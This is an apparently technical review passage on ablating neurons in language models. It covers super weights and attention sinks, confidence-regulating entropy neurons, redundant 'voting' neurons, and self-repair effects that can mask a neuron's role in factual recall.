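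Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored exactly zero on all seven benchmarks after losing their critical units. One benchmark has four options per question, so guessing would have scored about 25%. Another gave credit for any reply containing something that looked like code. The zeros therefore mean that the models had stopped producing readable answers, but they don't show whether any knowledge was lost. The Llama model printed a row of backslashes when asked for the capital of France, and did the same for 2 + 2.

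These units are not neurons in the sense used here. The published proportions imply about 230 million units in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, over 400 times its number of MLP neurons. Most of the critical units are in the down projection, the matrix that contains the write vectors, so they are probably coordinates of the MLP block's summed output.

Removing the critical units one at a time would have revealed little. Llama-3.2-1B has four of them, and its normal perplexity is 17.9. Zeroing any one raised perplexity to at most 18.5, zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9, and zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million.

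Reversing the units did far less harm than zeroing them. In Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity was 3.85 million with the seven units at zero, 26 with their signs reversed, and 189 at −5 times their normal values. The model seems to need large values there, whatever their sign. If the multiplier were swept from 1 to −3, as it was for entity cells, the model would collapse near zero but could still produce text at −3, so reporting only that last result would hide the collapse.

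### How a single weight can break a model

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced a similar collapse to a single weight in Llama-7B. Setting it to zero raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven tasks from 70% to 35%. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights raised perplexity only to 6.08.

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied why models often fail when asked to repeat one word many times, and traced the failure to a few neurons in early layers. Some of these neurons match the published locations of super weights: neuron 7,003 in layer 2 of Llama-7B, 7,890 in layer 1 of Llama 2 7B, and 7,310 in layer 1 of Mistral 7B. In these models, the super weight is one entry of the neuron's write vector.

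Together, the two studies suggest the following mechanism:

1. A token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. In Llama 2, the first attention layer mostly attends from each token to other tokens, which makes its output at the first position distinctive.
2. A neuron in layer 1 or 2 responds to this distinctive output with a very large activation.
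3. The super weight multiplies that activation and produces an enormous value in one coordinate of the residual stream, known as a massive activation.
4. This value persists in the stream through the rest of the model.
5. Attention heads in later layers direct much of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, and the sink can take up the excess while contributing little to the head's output.

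Removing the super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%. Attention heads then presumably spread their attention over ordinary words and mix irrelevant information into the stream. The model falls back on common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues restored the massive activation by hand, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

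Removing one of these neurons probably doesn't erase the facts the model has stored. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting one weight from OLMo-1B, then training a small patch to a single row of a weight matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without relearning the original weight. One row is much too small to hold everything the model had learned, so most of that information must have remained in the other weights.

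Such a neuron matters mainly at the first token. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues held one at an ordinary value at every other token, and scores on five benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points in each of three models. Researchers can therefore avoid this kind of collapse by leaving neurons unchanged at the first token, as *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) does in its zeroing experiments.

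The first token can also cause errors in the search for entity cells. If a prompt starts with a one-token name and the model adds no start marker, the name is the first token. A sink neuron will then respond to it strongly and steadily, which gives the neuron a high stability score. The same neuron would also rank highly for invented names, so running the search on those would reveal the error.

### When a narrow test misses the collapse

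Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because size doesn't reliably identify them. The super weight in Llama-7B, for example, is not its largest weight.

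Their result for OLMo-7B shows that a narrow test can miss severe damage. Zeroing two weights raised the model's perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. The test compares the probabilities of four fixed answers, and a model may rank these sensibly even when it can't write a sentence.

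The same could happen with control questions in a single-neuron test. If a researcher checks only whether "Paris" is more probable than three other cities, a model that no longer works could appear to recall facts about France almost as well as before.

### Neurons that change confidence

Removing some neurons, called "entropy neurons", changes the probability of nearly every answer but rarely changes which answer ranks first. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain how these neurons work and report finding them in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

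An entropy neuron has a long write vector, but it points in directions that the model almost ignores when scoring tokens. Let $z$ be the rest of the final residual stream, $a_j v_j$ the neuron's contribution, and $u_t$ the vector that the model uses to score token $t$. Because $u_t \cdot v_j$ is close to zero, the token's logit is approximately

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{u_t \cdot (z + a_j v_j)}{\sigma} \approx \frac{u_t \cdot z}{\sigma}$$

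where $\sigma$ is the size of the whole stream, by which the final normalization divides. The neuron contributes almost nothing to the top of the fraction but makes $\sigma$ larger. It therefore shrinks all the logits by the same factor, which makes the model less confident without changing the order of the answers.

The table shows how this affects a probability readout when only two answers are possible. In the second row, removing the neuron makes every logit 1.5 times as large. In the third, mean ablation raises the activation of a neuron that is normally barely active on these prompts, which halves every logit.

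| | Correct answer 2 logits ahead | Correct answer 1 logit behind |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Logits 1.5 times as large | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Logits halved | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The order of the answers is the same in every row, although the first column could suggest that mean ablation weakened the model's recall, and the second that removal did. Logit differences help with ceiling effects but don't solve this problem. Halving the logits reduces a difference of 2 by 1 and a difference of 6 by 3, so the facts that the model knows best appear to be damaged most.

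The solution is to measure the ablation's effect twice, once normally and once with $\sigma$ held at its value from the run without ablation. Stolfo and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small's overall loss. The two measurements were about the same for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons the effect was much smaller with $\sigma$ fixed. If a drop in the probability of "Dublin" disappears when $\sigma$ is fixed, the ablation changed the model's confidence rather than its recall.

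These neurons seem useful as a hedge. One of them makes the model's correct predictions slightly worse but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. GPT-2 becomes very sure of the next token when text repeats, and holding this neuron's activation down to its earlier average during the repetition reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency. Removing one could make the model seem to have forgotten facts about obscure places, because the probabilities of rare words would shift relative to common ones. To correct for this, researchers have to cancel the part of the logit change that varies with word frequency, since fixing $\sigma$ doesn't remove it.

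### The last layer of GPT-2

Removing neurons may not noticeably worsen a model's predictions on general text, and can even improve them. Balogh zeroed three groups of neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and measured perplexity on about 205,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

| Neurons zeroed | Suggested role | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | suppressing wrong candidates | 31.79 to 32.20 (+1.3%) |
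| 5 | favouring common function words | 31.79 to 31.86 (+0.2%) |
| 5 | detecting paragraph and clause boundaries | 31.79 to 31.69 (−0.3%) |

Removing the boundary neurons slightly improved the model's predictions. Balogh suggests they fire where the text is hard to predict and often push the model towards the wrong words. They might still be useful on other kinds of text.

The function-word neurons account for about half of the exception-handling neurons' output but barely affect perplexity. One reason for the small average effect is that zeroing them raised perplexity by 2.4% on one group of tokens and lowered it by 0.4% on another. Also, two of the five are among the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied, as are two of the ten in the first row. An entropy neuron can write a large vector while barely changing the ranking of words. Balogh gives a different explanation, that these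 neurons supply a constant offset that the rest of the stream makes redundant.

The choice of score also matters. Balogh's *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), an earlier study of the same layer, sorted tokens by how many of seven other neurons were active. Zeroing the whole last MLP block raised perplexity by 43.3% where none of the seven were active and by 10.1% where all were. But where all seven were active, the block lowered the correct token's probability by 0.020 on average, so removing it should raise that average even though it worsens perplexity. Both can happen because a few very improbable tokens can dominate perplexity. A block that spreads probability across more tokens would produce this pattern.

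### The dispute over image classifiers

Researchers were arguing about whether selective units matter before anyone looked for entity cells in language models. Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), measured how selectively units in image classifiers responded to one class of picture:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

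Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over the other classes. They then ablated units and measured how much overall accuracy fell. In one network, selectivity was almost unrelated to this drop, with a correlation of 0.095. In another, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less.

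Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They also found that removing one unit hardly changed overall accuracy and that a unit's selectivity predicted the overall loss poorly. But removing a unit often substantially reduced accuracy on a few classes, and selectivity helped predict which units mattered to a particular class.

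Both findings can be true because they concern different averages. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes. Removing a selective unit lowers accuracy on one class by 40 percentage points and leaves the rest unchanged, so overall accuracy falls by 0.04 points. Removing an unselective unit lowers accuracy on every class, and therefore overall, by 1 point. The unselective unit is then 25 times as important by overall accuracy, even though removing the selective unit does 40 times as much damage to its own class. With enough units of both kinds, selectivity would correlate negatively with overall importance.

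Leavitt and Morcos later trained networks to have much less selective units and found that they could classify images about as well as ordinary networks, and sometimes slightly better. A network can therefore do without selective units if it learns to from the start, but an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has.

Like perplexity, average accuracy on a test of facts can hide selective damage, so researchers should also list the facts with the largest losses. If most of these are about Ireland, the damage is selective. If they have nothing in common except that the model was unsure of them before the ablation, the damage is probably general.

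### When only fragile facts are tested

Mild general damage looks selective if the target facts are ones that the model only just gets right. Suppose an ablation takes 1.5 logits from the lead of every correct answer:

| Capital of | Lead before | Lead after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6.0 | 4.5 | still correct |
| Japan | 5.0 | 3.5 | still correct |
| Kenya | 2.5 | 1.0 | still correct |
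| Burkina Faso | 1.0 | −0.5 | wrong |

If a researcher studies a neuron for Burkina Faso and uses France and Japan as controls, the damage from removing it looks specific to Burkina Faso. Adding other famous countries as controls would only make the result look more convincing.

Something similar probably happens on the way to a complete collapse. In one 70-billion-parameter model, Qin and colleagues zeroed three critical units one after another and measured the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France. It was 0.74 after the first, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third. With two units gone, "Paris" was still the top answer, but the model might already have failed to recall a capital that started with a lower probability, and a researcher who stopped there could easily have reported selective forgetting.

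To check for general damage, the researcher can plot the loss on a few hundred facts against the intact model's lead on each one. General damage makes the model fail on facts with small leads, whatever they are about. If the neuron is specific to Burkina Faso, the model should do worse on facts about that country whether their leads are large or small, but still recall facts about other countries with similar leads.

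### A profile of the damage

No single score separates all these cases, so the researcher needs to measure several kinds of damage from the same ablation. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) does this for GPT-2's ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Mean-ablating the 1,000 neurons most strongly connected to the attention heads responsible for this ability removed 19.5% of the model's benefit from repetition, compared with a median of 0.1% for random sets of the same size. The loss on ordinary text rose by 0.11 nats, about 12% in perplexity, compared with 0.05 nats for the random sets. Ordinary text also contains repetition, so damage to this ability may account for part of the extra loss.

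For a neuron thought to serve one entity, the main cases should look like this:

| What the ablation did | Facts about the target | Equally fragile facts about others | Ordinary text | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired recall of one entity | fail, including confident ones | survive | almost unchanged | the worst-affected passages mention the entity |
| Broke an attention sink | fail | fail | perplexity rises enormously | sparing the first token prevents the damage |
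| Changed confidence | same top answers, different probabilities | same top answers, different probabilities | slightly better or worse | the effect mostly disappears when $\sigma$ is fixed |
| Did mild general damage | fragile ones fail | fail at a similar rate | slightly worse | the intact model's lead predicts which facts fail |

One neuron can fit more than one row. In OLMo-7B, reversing an entity's neuron also lowered recall about the control. The neuron might serve several entities, or the large change in its activation might have disrupted the text in general. Measuring perplexity at the same setting and having the model write a few sentences about something unrelated would help distinguish these explanations.

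## Why recall can survive the loss of a neuron that carries it

If a model still answers "Dublin" after a researcher sets a neuron to zero, the neuron may play no part in recalling Ireland's capital. Or it may contribute every time the intact model gives that answer, but the rest of the model contributes enough to produce the answer without it.

### Two causes that are each enough

Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. The house would still have burned without the lightning, so the lightning seems to have made no difference. The same reasoning applies to the grease fire, so neither event seems to have caused the house to burn down.

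Ablation relies on the same comparison, so it also fails to detect that both neurons contribute in the earlier example, where either one is enough to produce "Dublin". The experiment shows that the rest of the model can recall the fact without the neuron, but not whether the neuron contributes when it is present.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and also stops another cause from producing it. For example, an early neuron might promote "Dublin" and suppress a later neuron that would otherwise promote it too. Preemption is easier to detect because the later neuron becomes active when the researcher removes the early one. In overdetermination, the neurons are already active together, so removing one doesn't activate another, and a search that skips some combinations of neurons may miss them.

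### Six neurons that vote for a vowel

The most detailed example comes from grammar. The word after "an" nearly always starts with a vowel sound, and Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote such words. Each neuron is in a different layer, from layer 2 to layer 14.

The search did not start from any particular behaviour. For each of ten million prompts, Shilov and colleagues recorded the five most influential neurons in every layer they searched. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then split the resulting network into groups. Each group had to pass three tests on new prompts:

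- Zeroing the group changes the prediction a lot (a KL divergence of at least 0.7).
- Zeroing the other MLP neurons in the same layers changes it little (at most 0.2).
- Zeroing both together changes it a lot, so the layers do matter to the prediction.

In the last two tests, the researchers spared a few neurons that are influential on more than a fifth of all prompts.

On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", it changed the model's top prediction from "essential" to "crucial". Zeroing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the six and four of the spared neurons, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

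Shilov and colleagues then zeroed each of the 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests. They kept the other MLP neurons in the six layers at zero, again except for the spared ones. For easier reading, the last column converts each divergence $D$ to $e^{-D}$. This is the share of probability left on vowel-initial words if the intact model gives them all of it and the ablation lowers each word's probability by the same factor.

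| Members of the group removed | Mean KL divergence | Share left on vowel-initial words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 94% |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 | 93% to 94% |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 | 52% |
| L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 | 11% |
| All except L14:11888 | 0.68 | 51% |
| All six | 4.56 | 1% |

Neuron 11,888 in layer 14 is the strongest of the six, because it preserves much of the prediction by itself. Yet removing only this neuron from the full group barely changes the prediction. Without it, L5:3846 and L12:14182 keep the divergence at about 0.2. A researcher who removed the neurons one at a time would have dismissed all six. Their separate effects add up to a rise in divergence of about 0.1 at most, but removing all six together raises it by 4.5. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace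 each other.

In the intact model, losing one of the six neurons might matter even less, because other neurons in those layers could also contribute. But some of those other neurons probably promote words that start with consonants. On the 8,000 prompts, zeroing nearly everything in the six layers gave a median divergence of 3.15, which is lower than the median from zeroing only the six neurons.

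Another group in the same model, seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, has little redundancy. These neurons help the model repeat a name from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" after a mention of the file Delta.exe. Removing one of them, L23:6134, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. By the same conversion, the share left on the original predictions falls from 95% to less than 0.1%. Neither group recalls facts about the world, so these results don't show how redundant the neurons for Ireland's capital are. But they do mean we can't assume in advance whether a group's members are replaceable.

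### Facts spread over many neurons

Recall can also survive because each neuron supplies only a small part of the fact. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found the baseball neuron while studying how Pythia 2.8B recalls an athlete's sport. The team used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, and kept only those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

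They first reduced the model to the parts that matter for this task. The first two layers combine the tokens of the name at its last token. The MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a vector that contains the sport, and an attention head in layer 16 passes the sport on to the end of the prompt. Replacing everything from that head onwards with a simple readout, built from the head's weights, lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. When they also removed attention from layer 2 onwards and took the readout after layer 6, accuracy was still about 85%. Most of the recall therefore happens in five MLP blocks, which together have about 50,000 neurons.

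The model recognises a whole name in several steps, rather than through single neurons that fire only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together and then write everything it knows about him. Ablating single neurons had almost unrelated effects on different facts about Jordan. Among the neurons that write directly to the attention head, the neuron's own non-linear function produced only about 23% of its non-linear excess in the median case, because earlier neurons had already combined the names. Ablating the connections between the five blocks also significantly damaged recall, confirming that recognition takes several steps.

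Another hypothesis was that the early blocks scramble each name into a unique code and the later ones look up the sport from that code. The strict form of this hypothesis failed too, because a readout could already recover some information about the sport in the early blocks, and it improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The team say that they mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. The results suggest that many neurons over several layers contribute to it, though they don't rule out a tidier mechanism.

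If several neurons share the work of recalling a fact, removing one will rarely change the answer, though it may make the answer slightly less likely. The team therefore trust loss and KL divergence more than accuracy, and in their tests both changed much more than accuracy. The neurons need not contribute equally, since the baseball neuron had a noticeable effect by itself.

### Knowledge neurons that can replace each other

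In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) search more directly for replaceable neurons. They call them "degenerate knowledge neurons", after the biological term for different structures that can do the same job. Suppose a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 may do little, and so may suppressing neurons 3, 4 and 5, but suppressing all five loses the fact. Each of these neurons may also serve other facts, so they are not simply spare copies. A neuron that the model doesn't need to recall Ireland's capital might be essential for something else.

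Testing every subset of $n$ neurons takes $2^n$ ablations, so Chen and colleagues tested only pairs. They kept neurons whose individual ablation lowered the answer's probability by no more than a threshold $T_{\text{low}}$, then looked for pairs of these neurons whose joint ablation lowered it by more than a second threshold, $T_{\text{high}}$. They found such pairs in BERT, GPT-2 and multilingual models of both types.

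Unless $T_{\text{high}}$ is more than twice $T_{\text{low}}$, two neurons can meet the definition without replacing each other. With thresholds of 5 and 7 percentage points, two unrelated neurons that each cause a 4-point drop when ablated would qualify, because ablating both causes an 8-point drop. The search can also miss neurons that another neuron can fully replace, because it starts from neurons with high integrated-gradients scores and these neurons can have low ones.

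In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) clustered a fact's knowledge neurons into groups of any size, based on the strength of the connections between them, and kept the clusters that could produce the answer by themselves. In GPT-2, suppressing all of a fact's clusters lowered the answer's probability by 55.6% on average, and suppressing only some lowered it by 9.3%. If the effects simply added up, suppressing some would lower it by half as much on average as suppressing all, or about 28%. The remaining clusters therefore do seem to make up for the suppressed ones. But the researchers selected clusters that worked alone, which favours this result, and they compared their clusters with other ways of grouping the same neurons rather than with random neurons.

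The 2024 study also casts doubt on the earlier neuron pairs. When Chen and colleagues applied the 2023 method to GPT-2 on their new set of facts, suppressing one neuron in a pair raised the answer's probability by 0.8%, and suppressing both lowered it by only 0.9%.

Partial suppression sometimes made the right answer more likely, which Chen and colleagues attribute to compensation by the remaining neurons. The suppressed neurons may instead have been lowering the answer's probability. Balogh favours this second explanation for the similar rise in GPT-2 Small. On average, 7.3 of the 20 top-ranked neurons for each prompt belonged to the same set of 27, which Balogh believes control how the model selects its output and store no facts. Ablating attention heads, by contrast, lowered the answer's probability by 1.4 percentage points.

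### How later layers make up for a loss

Recall can survive even if the remaining neurons behave exactly as before, but later parts of a model can also change their output after an ablation in a way that offsets it. This is called self-repair. Researchers detect it by comparing the ablation's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the answer's logit when every later part keeps the output it had before the ablation. The total effect is the change when later parts are free to respond. If the direct effect is −0.5 and the total effect is −0.2, later parts have offset 0.3 of the drop in the logit.

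McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. They removed whole attention layers and whole MLP blocks from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output at the last token with outputs from 15 other prompts. After they removed an attention layer, later layers reacted in two ways:

- Another attention layer pushed harder for the answer. When they removed layer 18, for example, layer 20 did this.
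- Late MLP blocks, which often push against the model's top answer, pushed against it less.

In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Something other than dropout must have caused them, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it. Dropout switches off units at random during training, and earlier researchers had suspected that it teaches models to compensate.

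Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect after removing single attention heads, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found it in several model families, but it was partial and erratic. On some tokens there was hardly any repair, while on others the repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. They identified two partial causes.

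One is the final normalization. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ is the stream's size before the ablation and $S'$ its size afterwards, the answer's logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect of the ablation is −0.5, and the stream shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then falls by only 0.21, because the rescaling adds 0.29. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Much of this repair would disappear if they measured the answer's lead over a rival answer. A rival with a logit of 13 that the head doesn't affect would rise by 0.26, so the lead would still fall by 0.47.

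The other cause is a small number of neurons that partly erase what earlier layers have written. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by only 0.3. On more than 40% of the tokens tested for one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect, but which neuron did this varied between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

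### Repair that was there all along

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that some later parts of the intact model already oppose the neuron's signal. On their account, nothing switches on after an ablation, and this existing opposition weakens in proportion to how much of the signal the researcher removes.

Their test used the true-or-false statements described earlier. In each of four models, one or two neurons account for between 53% and 57% of the preference for the right verdict. In Llama 3 8B, a single neuron in layer 18 does so. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons' activations by known doses $\lambda$, where 1 is normal and −1 is the activation for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. For most of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

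$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A direction with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight. If its own contribution is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3, it contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is neutral, and 4 when the signal is reversed. A true backup's contribution would stay flat until the loss reached some level and then rise.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal, so those 16 made the loss worse. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two further doses, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten later attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the same kind of line, and all seven were counterweights.

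This is good evidence that much apparent repair is already present before the ablation. It is less clear how common counterweights are. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that write words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere in the models. Some of the 81 are directions in attention heads or combinations of neurons. The model also made only a single judgement at a single token, and it had to assess a fact rather than recall one.

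If the account is right, a small ablation effect can accurately reflect a neuron's net contribution. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the answer's logit and a counterweight subtracts 0.7 in response. The neuron's net contribution in the intact model is 0.3, which ablation measures correctly, while its direct effect of 1 is misleading. If instead a backup switches on when the neuron is ablated, the intact model gets the full 1 from the neuron, and ablation understates what the neuron normally does.

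### From attention heads to single neurons

Most of the evidence on self-repair comes from removing parts much larger than a neuron, such as whole layers (McGrath and colleagues) or whole heads (Rushing and Nanda). Repair by normalization should matter much less for a neuron. If a neuron supplies 1% of the stream's length at right angles to the rest, removing it shortens the stream by about 0.005%, so normalization hardly increases the other contributions. Ahmad and colleagues also found very little repair by rescaling, but they swapped activations rather than deleting them, which need not shrink the stream.

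Counterweights are more likely to matter, since Ahmad and colleagues found them by altering single neurons. But those neurons were exceptionally influential and were in the middle and later layers. Nobody in these studies removed a single neuron at an entity's name in layer 2 and checked whether later layers compensated for the loss. Any repair there would have to restore what the model knows about the entity, which may work differently from restoring the logit of one answer. I would therefore treat self-repair as only a possible reason for an entity cell's weak effect.

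### Ablating combinations of neurons

The most direct way to address redundancy is to remove several neurons together. Six neurons have only 64 combinations, but 20 have more than a million, and Qwen2.5-7B has about 140 billion pairs of neurons. Researchers therefore need a way to choose which combinations to test.

Researchers can search with less compute by removing the top-ranked neuron, ranking the others again with that neuron still missing, and repeating. Suppose either of two neurons is enough for the model to recall "Dublin", so both score zero while both are present. If the researcher happens to remove one, the other's score jumps. With three such neurons, removing one leaves two that still score zero, because either can make up for the loss of the other. The search works better when it starts from a group found by other means, such as neurons that are often active together.

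Ablating more neurons at once also does more general damage to the model, so comparing the result with the effect of ablating other, equally active neurons matters more. If researchers test many combinations and pick the most damaging one, they need to retest it on new prompts, as they would a top-ranked neuron, because chance may have inflated its measured effect.

The reverse test, which Shilov and colleagues used, keeps a small group of neurons and removes everything else in the same layers. It can reveal a neuron that is sufficient for recall but not necessary. But with so much removed, the model may rely on a route it doesn't normally use. Li and Janson similarly warn that when several paths lead to the same conclusion, optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model was not using.

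### Measuring direct and total effects

Comparing a neuron's direct and total effects takes little extra computation and shows whether later parts of the model have offset its loss. It can also reveal some of the redundancy. If two neurons write directly to the logit of "Dublin", removing one lowers the logit by that neuron's share, even when "Dublin" remains the top prediction. The redundancy can still go undetected if both neurons act through a later neuron that responds as strongly to one of them as to both.

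The comparison works only for neurons at the position where the model gives its answer. McGrath and colleagues explain that information can reach another position only through attention, so an entity cell that acts at the name has zero direct effect on an answer several tokens later, however much recall depends on it. The comparison has a similar problem with early layers even at the answer's position, where McGrath and colleagues found large total effects but almost no direct ones.

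Path patching is more useful for these neurons. It changes a neuron's signal along one chosen route and leaves the others alone. In the athlete study, Google DeepMind's team substituted activations for an athlete who plays a different sport to measure how much each part of the model affected the answer through the attention head in layer 16. For Ireland's capital, a researcher could send the neuron's signal from a prompt about France only to the heads that read the country's name. The researcher would have to identify those heads first, and the test would miss any effect that takes another route.

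### Freezing later layers

A researcher can prevent self-repair by holding later parts of the model at their outputs from the normal run. But freezing all of them also stops them from passing on the neuron's signal, which leaves only its direct effect. For an entity cell, that effect would be zero, and the researcher would learn nothing about the cell's role.

Freezing one suspected source of repair at a time is more informative. Freezing only the normalization, as described earlier, takes almost no extra computation. Freezing one suspected counterweight shows how much of the loss it was offsetting. In the example where the neuron adds 1 and the counterweight subtracts 0.7, ablating the neuron lowers the logit by 0.3 when the counterweight can change and by 1 when it is frozen.

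The extra 0.7 in the larger figure measures how strongly the neuron and its counterweight are connected, and does not mean that recall needs the neuron more. The frozen counterweight keeps subtracting 0.7 in response to a signal that is no longer there, which would not normally happen. The model therefore does worse than it would if the neuron and the counterweight were both absent.
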